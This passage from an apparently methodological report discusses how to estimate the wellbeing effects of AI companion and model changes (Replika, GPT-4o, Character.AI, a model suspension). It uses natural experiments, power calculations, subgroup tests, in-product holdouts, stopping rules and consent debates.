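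The model is hierarchical, so it estimates the jumps for all 19 events together and treats them as varying around an average that depends on the four risks. If a small forum shows an enormous jump based on a few posts, the model pulls that estimate toward the average for events with similar risks. It pulls the estimates for large forums less because they have more data.

#### Immediate rises in distress

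The table gives the estimates as percentage changes in the odds, with 95% intervals in parentheses. The right column shows how much larger the jump was when the disruption removed or restricted something that sustained the relationship.

| Type of expression | Rise after an average disruption | Extra rise where relationships were cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10.1% (0.3% to 20.6%) | None established |
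| Suicidal | 11.5% (−1.2% to 25.3%) | 45.6% (10.2% to 90.9%) |
| Stress | 5.8% (0.2% to 11.9%) | 12.3% (−1.3% to 28.0%) |
| Loneliness | None established | 35.2% (2.7% to 77.4%) |
| Depression | None established | 9.7% (−0.6% to 20.5%) |

Some intervals include zero because Do and colleagues chose which results to report by keeping the false sign rate, the expected share of reported effects that point in the wrong direction, at or below 5% across the whole set. The average rise in suicidal expression is therefore more likely than not to be real, but the data are also compatible with no rise.

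The 45.6% figure compares the change at disruptions that cut off relationships with the change at disruptions that didn't. If the 19 events had the same mix as all 30, of which 73% cut off relationships, the model's estimates would imply that the odds of suicidal expression rose by about 23% at disruptions that cut off relationships and fell by about 15% at the others. The fall probably happened because clumsy updates prompted many ordinary complaints, which reduced the share of posts about anything else, and not because people became less suicidal.

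Stress and anxiety tended to subside within the two weeks, at least after some events. Stress fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend, and anxiety fell about 2.5% a day faster where relationships had been cut off. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no practical help, with odds 49% higher than at events with help (interval 7% to 108%). This is a reason to test such help in an experiment, since companies that provide it may also differ in other ways. It is also hard to separate four risks with only 19 events.

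#### How far to trust the result

For most events, Do and colleagues required documented complaints before adding them to the list, so their data mostly covers disruptions that visibly upset people and leaves out updates that nobody minded. The 10.1% and 11.5% figures therefore can't predict the effect of a typical model change.

The requirement that an event provoke complaints biases the comparison between kinds of events less, and probably in the opposite direction. Do and colleagues waived it when users completely lost access to a companion, and they counted all of the withdrawals as cutting off relationships. Milder events were included only if they provoked complaints, which should make them look worse and shrink the gap. The gap for suicidal expression was still large.

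A change in who posts is a more serious problem. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 posts a day, and the classifier flags 2% of them. After a disruption, people who normally only read the forum write another 1,000 a day, and the classifier flags 3% of those because these people have always been more distressed than the regular posters. The overall share rises by a quarter, to 2.5%, although nobody's wellbeing has changed. Following only people who posted both before and after the event would remove this problem, but the analysis used daily totals for whole forums.

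The classifiers could also count complaints as distress, because someone who writes that a company "killed" her companion is using words that also appear in suicidal posts. In earlier tests the classifiers were about 90% accurate. If 1% of posts were suicidal and a classifier labeled 90% of both suicidal and non-suicidal posts correctly, it would flag 10.8% of all posts, and only about one in twelve of those would be suicidal. A small change in vocabulary could then change the number of flagged posts.

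Some event dates are uncertain because companies announced changes weeks ahead or introduced them gradually, but the statistical model allows only one starting date per event. If people became upset at the announcement, some of their distress is counted in the trend from before the event, and the estimated jump is usually too small. This partly offsets the other biases, but nobody knows by how much.

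Do and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe their results as changes in what communities express, not in individuals' mental health. Their results also combine several effects. When a service shuts down entirely, for instance, the effect of losing it is combined with the effect of no longer using it, and there is no replacement whose behavior could affect users. Scientific American reports that Jaime Banks, a researcher who learned that the companion app Soulmate was about to close, got ethics approval within about 24 hours and heard from dozens of its users, many of whom were grieving. By then it was too late to measure how they had felt before they knew about the closure.

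### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content in the app. The company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without telling them. Companions that had joined in now answered sexual messages with "let's change the subject". Because a regulator's concern about minors prompted the change, rather than a shift in users' wellbeing, its timing is less likely to be confounded with wellbeing than the timing of a rollback after complaints.

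De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Posts containing phrases such as "I feel alone" or "I want to die" rose almost 16-fold, from 4 before the change to 63 after it. People were also writing about four times as many posts a day (374, up from 93), so the share of posts containing these phrases rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%.

The team also compared the change with the same weeks a year earlier. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February in 2023 but fell by 1 point in 2022, a difference-in-differences of 12 points. A similar comparison with a later Replika update gave 15 points. These comparisons make it unlikely that the season, or a general dislike of updates, caused the increase.

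The Reddit data don't show how much users' wellbeing changed, because a post can be negative without its writer being unwell. About 38% of the negative posts contained words such as "refund", "money" or "rejection". Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labeled as sad. They found explicit sadness in 65, and 40 posts linked it to losing the original Replika. Because posting rose fourfold, the two periods also probably involve different people. De Freitas and colleagues accept that the data can't establish causation, but many people explicitly attributed their distress to the change, so it probably hurt some of them. We can't tell from the data what share of users it hurt, or whether they were a small minority who posted a great deal.

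The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* describes similar evidence from a survey taken soon afterwards. Users who felt that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. But unhappy people may be more likely to see a change as a loss of identity.

Existing users lost a sexual relationship with their companion and also had the companion refuse one. People who joined in the following weeks would have experienced only the refusal, so a survey of them could have measured its effect separately from that of the loss.

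### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. After paying customers protested, it reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) wrote that some subscribers had wanted more time to adjust and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

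Naito examined 150 posts from the first two days after the August removal. He found expressions of attachment in 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. He collected the posts by searching for reactions to the removal, and more than 90% came from X. The sample therefore shows what kinds of reaction people posted, but not how common grief was among GPT-4o's users. It also includes no earlier posts by the same people, so it can't show whether anyone's wellbeing changed.

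#### Free and paying users in August 2025

Subscribers lost GPT-4o for about a day, while free users lost it for good. Nobody appears to have used this difference to compare the two groups. Researchers with surveys from July and September could have compared the change in loneliness among free users who had relied on GPT-4o with the change among similar subscribers. The difference would estimate the combined effect of losing GPT-4o and using its replacement.

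Free users who badly missed GPT-4o could pay to get it back, so researchers would need to group people by the plan they had before GPT-5's release. The comparison would also assume parallel trends, meaning that wellbeing would have changed by the same amount in free and paying users if both groups had had the same access to GPT-4o. Some subscribers may have switched to GPT-5 voluntarily, which would make the estimate smaller than the effect of losing GPT-4o on people who would have kept using it.

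#### The last users in February 2026

By January 2026, 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI. A survey of 10,000 typical users would include about ten of them, so researchers would need the company's records to find enough people. These users had kept choosing the old model for months after a newer one was available, so losing it could affect them much more than it would affect people whose model changed overnight. An estimate from this group would help in deciding how to support the most attached users, but it would be a poor guide to how a typical user reacts.

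The two weeks' notice makes it uncertain which wellbeing score to use as the baseline. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were protesting before the retirement, partly because they found the newer model cold. Users who filled in a questionnaire on 12 February may therefore have been grieving already, so the fair baseline is their score before 29 January. GPT-4o also remained available to developers through the API, so some people with technical skills could keep talking to it.

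People also differed in what they used next. OpenAI says users of its newer models can pick a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the warmth, and some people will have switched to another company's assistant. The newer models may have helped some users in one respect, since Keeman and Keeman found them better at recognizing a crisis. That benefit could offset the distress of losing GPT-4o, in which case a study of average wellbeing would find no effect.

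OpenAI could have better separated the effect of losing GPT-4o from the effect of its replacement's behavior by randomly giving half of GPT-4o's last users a replacement with a friendly default style and the other half one with the standard style. Both groups would have lost the same model, so a difference between them would have come from the replacement. That difference could still have partly reflected the loss, because a friendlier replacement might also make people miss GPT-4o less.

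### Character.AI and the age limit

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November, as reported by Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. It limited them to two hours a day in the meantime. The rule treats two people born a few weeks apart very differently, so researchers could use a method called regression discontinuity. It compares people just below a cutoff with people just above it, on the assumption that they would otherwise be nearly the same:

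effect at the limit = average score just below 18 − average score just above 18

Suppose loneliness falls by 0.1 points with each month of age, and losing access adds 1.5 points. If we compare everyone aged 16 or 17 with everyone aged 18 or 19, the groups are two years apart on average, so the younger group is 2.4 points lonelier because of age alone, and the total gap is 3.9 points. With regression discontinuity, we fit one line to the scores of people under 18 and another to the scores of those over 18, and the gap between the lines at the 18th birthday is 1.5 points.

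Other things change at 18, such as legal rights and the rules of other websites. Even before the ban, Character.AI gave teenagers a version that limited romantic and mature content. Researchers can therefore measure the gap at 18 before the ban and subtract it from the gap afterward. If the gap was 0.5 points before and 1.5 points after, the ban accounts for 1 point.

#### False ages

Before the new checks, users gave their own date of birth and could easily enter a false one, according to a guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site. How much false dates harm a study depends on whether researchers know users' true ages.

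If they do, false dates only weaken the first stage. Suppose the ban blocks 60% of people just under 18, because the others gave an adult's date of birth, and wrongly blocks 5% of people just over 18. The first stage is then 55 percentage points. A 1-point gap in loneliness would mean an effect of 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8 points, on the people whose access the limit changed. That estimate leaves out the teenagers who lied to keep their chats, who may be the most attached to them.

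If researchers have only the ages in the company's records, the estimate can be badly wrong. Imagine 1,000 people just below the limit and 1,000 just above it, with an average loneliness of 42 in both groups, and a ban that has no effect. Among the younger ones, 200 are very attached to their characters and score 50, while the other 800 score 40. The 200 change their stated age to 18:

| Group in the company's records | People | Average loneliness |
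|---|---|---|
| Just below 18 | 800 | 40.0 |
| Just above 18 | 1,200 | 43.3 |

The ban would appear to have made teenagers 3.3 points less lonely. An unusual number of accounts with ages just over the limit suggests that teenagers are lying about their age, but they may also claim to be 25, in which case no such cluster appears. Using the birth dates on file before the ban was announced would exclude people who lied because of it, but not those who had already lied to avoid the earlier restrictions on teenagers.

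According to PiunikaWeb (2025), the company's new age checks estimate age mostly from login information, activity on the platform and data from other companies. If how people chat helps determine whether the system treats them as adults, those on either side of the age limit may differ in the behavior that researchers want to study. Researchers would need separate records of each user's stated age, estimated age and any age confirmed by an identity document.

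#### Turning 18 soon after the ban

Even with perfect age records, the comparison would suit short losses better than long ones. A boy who was 17 years and 11 months old on 25 November would know that he'd get his access back in a month. For him, the ban is closer to the temporary breaks in section five than to a permanent loss. To study a six-month loss, researchers would have to look at people who were at least six months short of 18 when the ban began, and assume that the trend with age would have continued in a straight line without the ban. The results would be even less informative about a 14-year-old, who may have relied on the characters for different reasons and faces a wait of years.

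#### A cutoff that users could not change

Replika created a more reliable cutoff when it restored erotic role-play on 24 March 2023. Only people who had joined before 1 February could return to the earlier version, and by then nobody could change when they had joined. Researchers could have compared paying users who joined in the last days of January with those who joined in the first days of February.

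Both groups had the feature for a few days at most before it disappeared, so neither had much to miss. After 24 March, only one group could have it. Any difference in their wellbeing would have come mostly from the companion's current behavior rather than from losing the feature. Publicity about the change may have altered who joined after 3 February, so the comparison would have been most reliable among people who joined within a day or two of the cutoff, but there were fewer of them to study.

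### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a US government order created an unusually clean natural experiment, because neither the date users lost access to an AI model nor the date they regained it depended on how they were doing. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Three days later, the government told the company to suspend access by all foreign nationals on national security grounds, and Anthropic shut the model off for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Access returned 19 days later, on 1 July.

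Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used this on-off-on pattern to study programmers' productivity, not their wellbeing. The outcome was whether a proposed change to a program's code, called a pull request, became part of the project within seven days. She followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and never Fable 5. The main estimate was:

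effect of access = average of the two periods with Fable 5 − the period without it

Each period's figure is the difference between the two groups, after adjusting for each developer's usual rate and for the calendar day. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to 4.3), so the data are compatible with no effect. Something other than access could explain a real difference only if it affected just the Fable 5 users, started on 12 June and ended on 1 July.

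Hua also compared the weeks before Fable 5's release with the suspension. Nobody had the model in either period, so the gap between the groups should not have changed. The estimated change was −2.6 points (−6.2 to 1.1), which is compatible with zero but larger than the main estimate. A wellbeing study with only a few hundred users would probably face the same problem, since ordinary fluctuations could easily exceed an effect of 0.05 or 0.10 SD.

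Fable 5 accounted for 82% of the group's labeled pull requests before the suspension, under 1% during it and 27% afterwards, so the first stage was strong when the model disappeared and much weaker when it returned. Hua kept everyone in the original group, whether or not they went back to the model. Fable 5's share averaged about 54 percentage points higher in the two periods with access than during the suspension. Dividing the 1.4-point effect by this first stage (1.4 / 0.54) gives about 2.6 points per pull request made with Fable 5, close to her own estimate of 2.7.

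A similar suspension of a companion could help separate the effect of switching models from the effect of losing a companion, if new users were compared with long-term ones. People who had used it for only three days would probably not be attached yet, so any change in their wellbeing would mostly reflect the difference between the models. Among people who had talked to the same companion for a year, the change would also include the effect of the loss. They also wouldn't know whether it was coming back, which could itself be distressing. As with the April 2025 update, only wellbeing surveys already running when access ended could measure the change.

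## Vulnerable users, rare harms and experiments at product scale

Researchers who already have a wellbeing survey running when a model changes can still miss serious harm if it affects only a few users. The users most at risk are probably those who were already very lonely, depressed or suicidal, and an ordinary sample contains few of them.

People debating the risks often mix up three claims about these vulnerable users. Each needs different data:

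| Claim | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable people use assistants more | A measure of vulnerability from before people start, then records of how much they use an assistant |
| Assistants harm vulnerable people more | A randomized experiment that compares the effect on people who were already vulnerable with the effect on everyone else |
| Assistants make people vulnerable | A randomized experiment that starts with people who are not vulnerable and counts how many in each group become so |

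If vulnerable people simply use assistants more than others do, the assistants may be harmless or even helpful. If assistants harm vulnerable people more than others, a company could change how its assistant treats people who show signs of distress. If assistants make people vulnerable, protecting only those who are already struggling would help everyone else only after they had been harmed.

There is good evidence that distressed people are more likely to turn to assistants for emotional support. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI, and almost half of those in severe psychological distress, had sought help from it with their mental health. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that AI with a relational style appeals especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents.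 Neither finding shows how the assistants affected these people.

Stanford HAI's headline that AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users goes further than the article's data, which come from a single survey of Character.AI users. Heavier use initially seemed to go with higher wellbeing, but among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, it went with lower wellbeing. Companions might harm isolated people more, or isolated people might use them most when life is going badly. The survey also asked about confidants too late to show who was isolated before using companions. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the paper behind the article, reports that about half of the participants had already used the service for more than a year. If using companions had led some of them to lose friends, their small networks would be a result of use.

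The evidence that assistants make people vulnerable is weaker. The French experiment in section four found that people asked to have daily personal conversations became lonelier on average, but an average doesn't show how many became severely lonely. Kirk and colleagues looked for individuals who showed a warning sign, becoming sadder about parting from the AI while enjoying it less. They estimated that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. But they sorted people by the direction of each trend, so a tiny change could count, and the pattern doesn't itself measure poor wellbeing.

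### Why vulnerability has to be measured first

Sorting people by how they are doing after an experiment can reverse its result. Suppose a computer gives 1,000 people an assistant and 1,000 others nothing. In each group, 100 people start with a loneliness score of 60 and the other 900 start at 40. The assistant raises the scores of 50 people from 40 to 55 and affects nobody else. A researcher who measures loneliness only at the end, and calls everyone above 50 vulnerable, would find this:

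| | Assistant | No assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vulnerable" at the end | 58.3 (150 people) | 60.0 (100 people) | −1.7 |
| Everyone else | 40.0 (850 people) | 40.0 (900 people) | 0 |

The assistant harmed 50 people badly and helped no one, yet it seems to help vulnerable people and have no effect on the rest. This is because the 50 people it harmed moved into the vulnerable group and lowered that group's average score. Sorting people by their starting scores would have shown no effect on the vulnerable and an average rise of 0.8 points among the others.

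In an experiment on a model update, "before exposure" means before the update. A survey from the previous month is enough to test whether the update harms people who were already struggling, but it can't show whether a year of using the earlier version caused their struggles.

### Estimating effects by subgroup

With a starting measure, researchers can estimate both effects in one model:

later score = α + β × assigned + γ × vulnerable + δ × assigned × vulnerable + other influences

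"Assigned" is 1 for people given the new version and 0 for the others, and "vulnerable" is 1 for people who were vulnerable at the start. The effect is β on people who were not vulnerable and β + δ on vulnerable people, so whether the assistant harms vulnerable people more depends on δ.

A common mistake is to conclude that a harm is confined to vulnerable people because the effect is statistically significant for them and not for others. Suppose loneliness rises by 0.20 SD among vulnerable people, with a margin of error of 0.18, and by 0.10 SD among the others, with a margin of 0.12. Only the first result is statistically significant, but the estimate of δ, the difference between the two effects, is 0.10 with a margin of about 0.22, so the effects could easily be equal.

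In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano compared more and less vulnerable people who were assigned to use Replika. An algorithm sorted them into 31 who were more vulnerable and 47 who were less so, using first-day measures of mental health conditions, social health, loneliness, self-esteem and neuroticism. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they thought the chatbot had affected their social lives (p = 0.40).

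This is weak evidence that vulnerable people are at no extra risk. With groups this small, the researchers would probably have missed any difference below about 0.45 SD. They also compared vulnerable Replika users with less vulnerable Replika users, on a measure that doesn't distinguish help from harm. A more direct test would have compared loneliness between vulnerable people given Replika and vulnerable people given word games, though with even fewer people.

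#### Testing many subgroups

Researchers who test enough subgroups will find a difference somewhere. If a new persona has no effect on anyone and a company tests it in 20 separate subgroups, the chance of at least one significant result is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The strict correction mentioned in sections four and five, called Bonferroni, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Kirk and colleagues used a less strict method, called Benjamini-Hochberg, which aims to keep false findings to about 5% of all reported findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. The largest p-value below its own threshold counts as a finding, as do all smaller ones. With five subgroups and p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.040, 0.30 and 0.70, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04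 and 0.05. Two subgroups pass, but only one would pass Bonferroni's threshold of 0.01.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether two measures of earlier use changed the effect of giving up AI on loneliness. Account age changed it significantly (p = 0.021), but minutes of daily use did not (p = 0.965). If these were the only two tests, the result for account age would still be narrowly significant after either correction. The result for daily use is a reason not to assume that heavy users are the vulnerable group, although the trial excluded light users.

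A company with millions of users can search for affected subgroups in one random half of its data and test only the most worrying ones in the other half, which is a better option than correcting its p-values. A difference that arose by chance in the first half will rarely appear again in the second.

### When one user in twenty is affected

To compare two averages, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, researchers need this many people in each group:

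n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

Suppose 5% of users are vulnerable, and a new persona makes them 0.2 SD lonelier without affecting anyone else. The average effect over all users is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01 SD. The number of people needed depends heavily on what the researchers know about them:

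| Design | People per group |
|---|---|
| General trial that tests only the overall average | 157,000 |
| General trial that measures vulnerability first and tests the vulnerable 5% | 7,850 |
| Trial that recruits only vulnerable people | 392 |

Detecting the effect in the overall average takes 400 times as many people as the targeted trial, because the average dilutes the effect by a factor of 20 and the sample has to grow with the square of that factor. None of the month-long trials in section three came close to 157,000 people, or even to 7,850 per group, so their results are compatible with a harm of this kind.

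Researchers still have to screen about 15,700 users to find 784 vulnerable people for the two groups, but they then have to follow only those 784. If screening mistakes mean that only half the people recruited are vulnerable, the average effect falls to 0.1 SD and the number of people needed rises to 1,570 per group. A trial limited to vulnerable people also can't show whether the persona harms them more than it harms other users.

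### OpenAI's figures on signs of distress

Some of the worst outcomes are far rarer than one in twenty. OpenAI's latest published rates appear to be those in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The last column of the table applies them to 800 million weekly users, the approximate number in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

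| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, so the rows cannot be summed. The two figures for suicide also use different definitions. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

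These rates describe who uses ChatGPT and what they write. They don't estimate harm, because many of these people would have been just as distressed without ChatGPT. OpenAI also reported that an update had cut undesirable replies in such conversations by 65% to 80%. That figure measures the model's behavior against the company's own standards and doesn't show whether users were better off.

#### Detecting a change in a rare outcome

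Suppose a company wants to know whether a new persona raises the weekly share of users with signs of suicidal planning by a tenth, from 0.15% to 0.165%. For a comparison of two shares, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

This gives about 1.1 million people in each group, of whom about 1,650 would show the signs in one group and 1,810 in the other. No university could run such a trial, but its 2.2 million participants would be less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

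False positives make changes harder to detect. OpenAI compares its system to a test for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If only a third of flagged users showed signs of suicidal planning, a 10% rise in the number of such users would raise the share of users flagged by 3.3%. Detecting that increase would take about 9.6 million people per group.

A longer experiment would need fewer people because more users would show signs at some point. If 1% of users showed signs over three months, about 163,000 people per group would be enough to detect a 10% relative rise, from 1% to 1.1%, assuming the signs were identified accurately.

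The larger difficulty is that a persona can change what people reveal. Users may tell a warm assistant about suicidal thoughts that they would have kept from a formal one. The flagged share would then rise even though nobody felt worse, and some people might be safer because the assistant could direct them to help. Researchers need an outcome that doesn't depend on the conversation, such as a questionnaire with the same wording for both groups.

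### Randomizing inside a live product

AI companies already have most of what they need to run such experiments, because they routinely give different versions to different users. Typically, software combines each account's ID with the experiment's name and converts the result into an effectively random number from 0 to 99. Accounts numbered 0 to 97 might get an update while those numbered 98 and 99 keep the old version. The randomly chosen group that keeps the old version is called a holdout. At ChatGPT's size, a 2% holdout would contain about 16 million people.

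A holdout can reveal harm that develops too slowly for a short test before release. The company has to keep the old version running, though, and new features may not work with it. If holdout users also don't get later updates, the comparison after a year measures the combined effect of all the changes. The company could start a new, smaller holdout for each major update to help separate their effects.

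As with any update, the comparison also includes the effect of taking the old version away from existing users. To isolate the effect of the behavior itself, the company can randomly assign people to a version when they open their accounts.

#### Assigning accounts instead of conversations

To measure how an assistant affects wellbeing, a company has to give each account one version and keep it there. If a user gets a warm assistant on Monday and a formal one on Tuesday, nobody can tell which of them affected her loneliness at the end of the month. A company can choose a version at random for each conversation when it wants to know which of two replies people prefer.

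The analysis also has to count accounts. One user's messages resemble each other, so 50 messages from one person contain much less information than one message from each of 50 people. Statisticians use this formula for how far the resemblance inflates the required sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of messages per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With 50 messages and a correlation of 0.2, the result is 10.8, so an analyst who treated the messages as independent would overestimate the information in the data by a factor of almost 11.

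Accounts don't correspond exactly to people. Someone with a work account and a private one may get both versions of the assistant, and a couple may share one account. Both situations make the groups more alike and shrink the estimated effect.

#### Spillovers between users

Comparing randomly assigned groups normally relies on each person's version affecting only that person, but users of an assistant can affect their friends, partners and colleagues. Suppose a new version makes people lonelier by leading them to confide in the assistant instead of calling their friends, and the friends become lonelier too. If some of those friends are in the holdout group, average loneliness rises there as well, and the difference between the groups understates the harm.

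Effects can also spread between experimental groups through news. Holdout users who read that everyone else has a friendlier assistant may feel deprived, and screenshots of an alarming reply can upset people who would never have received it.

Assigning whole schools, workplaces or towns to one version keeps most friends in the same group, but it requires more users, by the same formula as for messages. With 100 users in each cluster and a correlation of only 0.01 between their loneliness scores, the sample has to be about twice as large. A large company could reach that size, though it would have to know which users belong together, and collecting that information raises privacy problems.

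### Engagement as a substitute for wellbeing

Companies mostly judge their experiments by data they already collect, such as how long people chat, whether they come back and which replies they prefer. Section six described how OpenAI released a sycophantic update after tests of this kind. OpenAI later ran a similar check on its "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. It reported that in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This is a sensible test of whether the feature spoils ordinary conversations, but it can't show whether people at risk fare better.

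Less use is no more reliable a sign of wellbeing than more use. In its first report on teenagers, in October 2026, OpenAI said that they used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). When a break reminder appeared, nearly half of the teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). OpenAI presented this as evidence that its measures were working.

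Many of those chats would have ended within five minutes anyway. If 40% would have and 48% did, the reminder stopped only 8% of them. OpenAI could find the true figure by withholding the reminder from a random group of accounts. That experiment would measure the reminder's effect on use but not on wellbeing, since a teenager who closes ChatGPT may go to see a friend or open another app. An average of 15 minutes also gives little information about the heaviest users, who may include those most at risk.

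A company could test whether engagement is an acceptable proxy for wellbeing by measuring both in several dozen experiments. If the versions that raised engagement also tended to raise wellbeing, engagement would be a useful early signal. If not, the company would know to stop relying on it.

No AI company appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigned an assistant's behavior inside a live product and measured users' wellbeing. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) tracked psychological functioning among ordinary users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, over their first four weeks and compared the changes with engagement. The study had no random assignment, so it can't establish that Ash caused the changes. People often seek help when they feel worst, so many would have improved without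 the app, and those who felt it helping may have used it more. Three of the four researchers list an affiliation with Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. The Facebook and Instagram experiment in section five randomly assigned people and measured their wellbeing on a very large scale, but it tested the effect of leaving the platforms, not of changing how they work.

### Who takes part

Researchers often exclude people with recent suicidal thoughts or severe mental illness from trials. This protects them from a treatment that might make them worse, and spares researchers responsibility for a crisis they aren't equipped to handle. But the trials then can't show how the treatment affects these people. Doctors can withhold a new drug from such patients until someone has studied it, but anyone can open a chatbot. OpenAI's figures suggest that over a million people with signs of suicidal planning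 use ChatGPT in a week.

Trials can miss vulnerable people even when they exclude no one. Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the UK population in age, gender and race, but someone in a crisis is unlikely to sign up for a month of daily paid tasks. Every conversation had a "Report Harm" button, which participants used only for technical problems. That is more reassuring about common harms than about rare ones. If none of n people is harmed, the data are still compatible with a harm rate of up to about 3/n. For the 1,996 people in the month-long trial, that is 0.15%, the same as OpenAI's rate for suicidal planning. This estimate also assumes that anyone harmed would have noticed and pressed the button.

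Including people at risk in an experiment is easiest to defend when neither version of the assistant withholds help from them. For example, a company could randomly assign distressed users to one of two prompts that encourage them to contact a friend, with the same crisis safeguards in both groups. It would be much harder to justify giving suicidal people a more sycophantic assistant to see whether they got worse. Researchers can study sycophancy in this group more safely by testing whether reducing it helps.

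#### Stopping rules

A stopping rule specifies in advance what evidence of harm will end an experiment early. An independent board usually checks the data at fixed points and can see results that the researchers can't. If the board tests for harm five times at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%, so most rules require stronger evidence at the early checks. A board may reasonably accept more false alarms about suicide than about mild boredom, because stopping too late would be much worse than stopping too soon.

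Large harms show up quickly because detecting them takes fewer users. If a new version doubled the share of users with signs of suicidal planning, from 0.15% to 0.30%, about 16,000 people per group would be enough to detect the change, compared with 1.1 million per group for a 10% rise. This is a strong reason to release an update to a small random group first and expand only after each check.

If a participant shows signs of a crisis, the company can move her to whichever version it considers safest, but analysts should still count her in her original group. Otherwise, a harmful version would look safer each time someone it had harmed left the group.

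### Consent and the Facebook experiment

Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent, monitored participants' welfare, and explained the research to everyone at the end. Asking for consent can affect the results, since people who know what a study is about may behave differently. Guingrich and Graziano partly addressed this by waiting until the last day to ask participants for their Replika conversations, so that people would not chat differently because they expected researchers to read them. Participants had agreed to the trial at the start and could refuse to share the conversations.

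The best-known dispute about consent in a live product concerns *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), by Adam Kramer of Facebook, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds. It left out a share of friends' posts containing positive words for some users, and a share of those containing negative words for others. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote, and slightly more negative ones. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations. The study measured only the words people used, so it can't show whether anyone felt worse.

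Nobody told the users they were in an experiment, offered them a way out, or screened out people who were depressed. The researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

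#### Untested updates as experiments

Some defenders of the study replied that Facebook constantly changed its News Feed, with unknown effects on users' moods, and that people objected only when the company tried to measure those effects. The legal scholar Michelle Meyer called this the "A/B illusion", the tendency to see a test of two practices as more suspect than imposing one of them on everyone untested. The argument applies at least as well to AI. OpenAI's April 2025 update reached hundreds of millions of people without their consent. Releasing it to a random tenth of users for a month, with a short questionnaire, would have exposed far fewer people and taught the company much more.

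There are three good replies. First, a company that releases an update to everyone at least believes it is an improvement, whereas an experimenter may assign people to a version because it might hurt them. Second, if releasing untested updates is wrong, the remedy could be to ask for consent to both updates and research, instead of dropping the requirement for research. Third, a wellbeing study collects sensitive answers that an ordinary update doesn't need, and a company could misuse them, for instance by aiming advertisements at lonely people.

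The argument from untested updates is therefore convincing only for versions that the company would release anyway. For those versions, random assignment changes only who gets the update first, and the study mainly adds the questionnaire and closer monitoring. The argument doesn't justify creating a worse version for research. The Facebook study is doubtful on these grounds because it was meant to learn whether emotions spread, not to choose between two feeds that the company planned to offer.

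For most updates, a company could ask users once to agree to get new versions in random order and answer occasional questions about how they feel, and let them withdraw easily. Those who agree will differ from those who refuse, so the results may not apply to everyone, but random assignment among the volunteers would still give a fair comparison. The company could also invite extra users who report loneliness or distress, so that the experiment includes enough of them to measure the effect.

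## What an AI company would need to log

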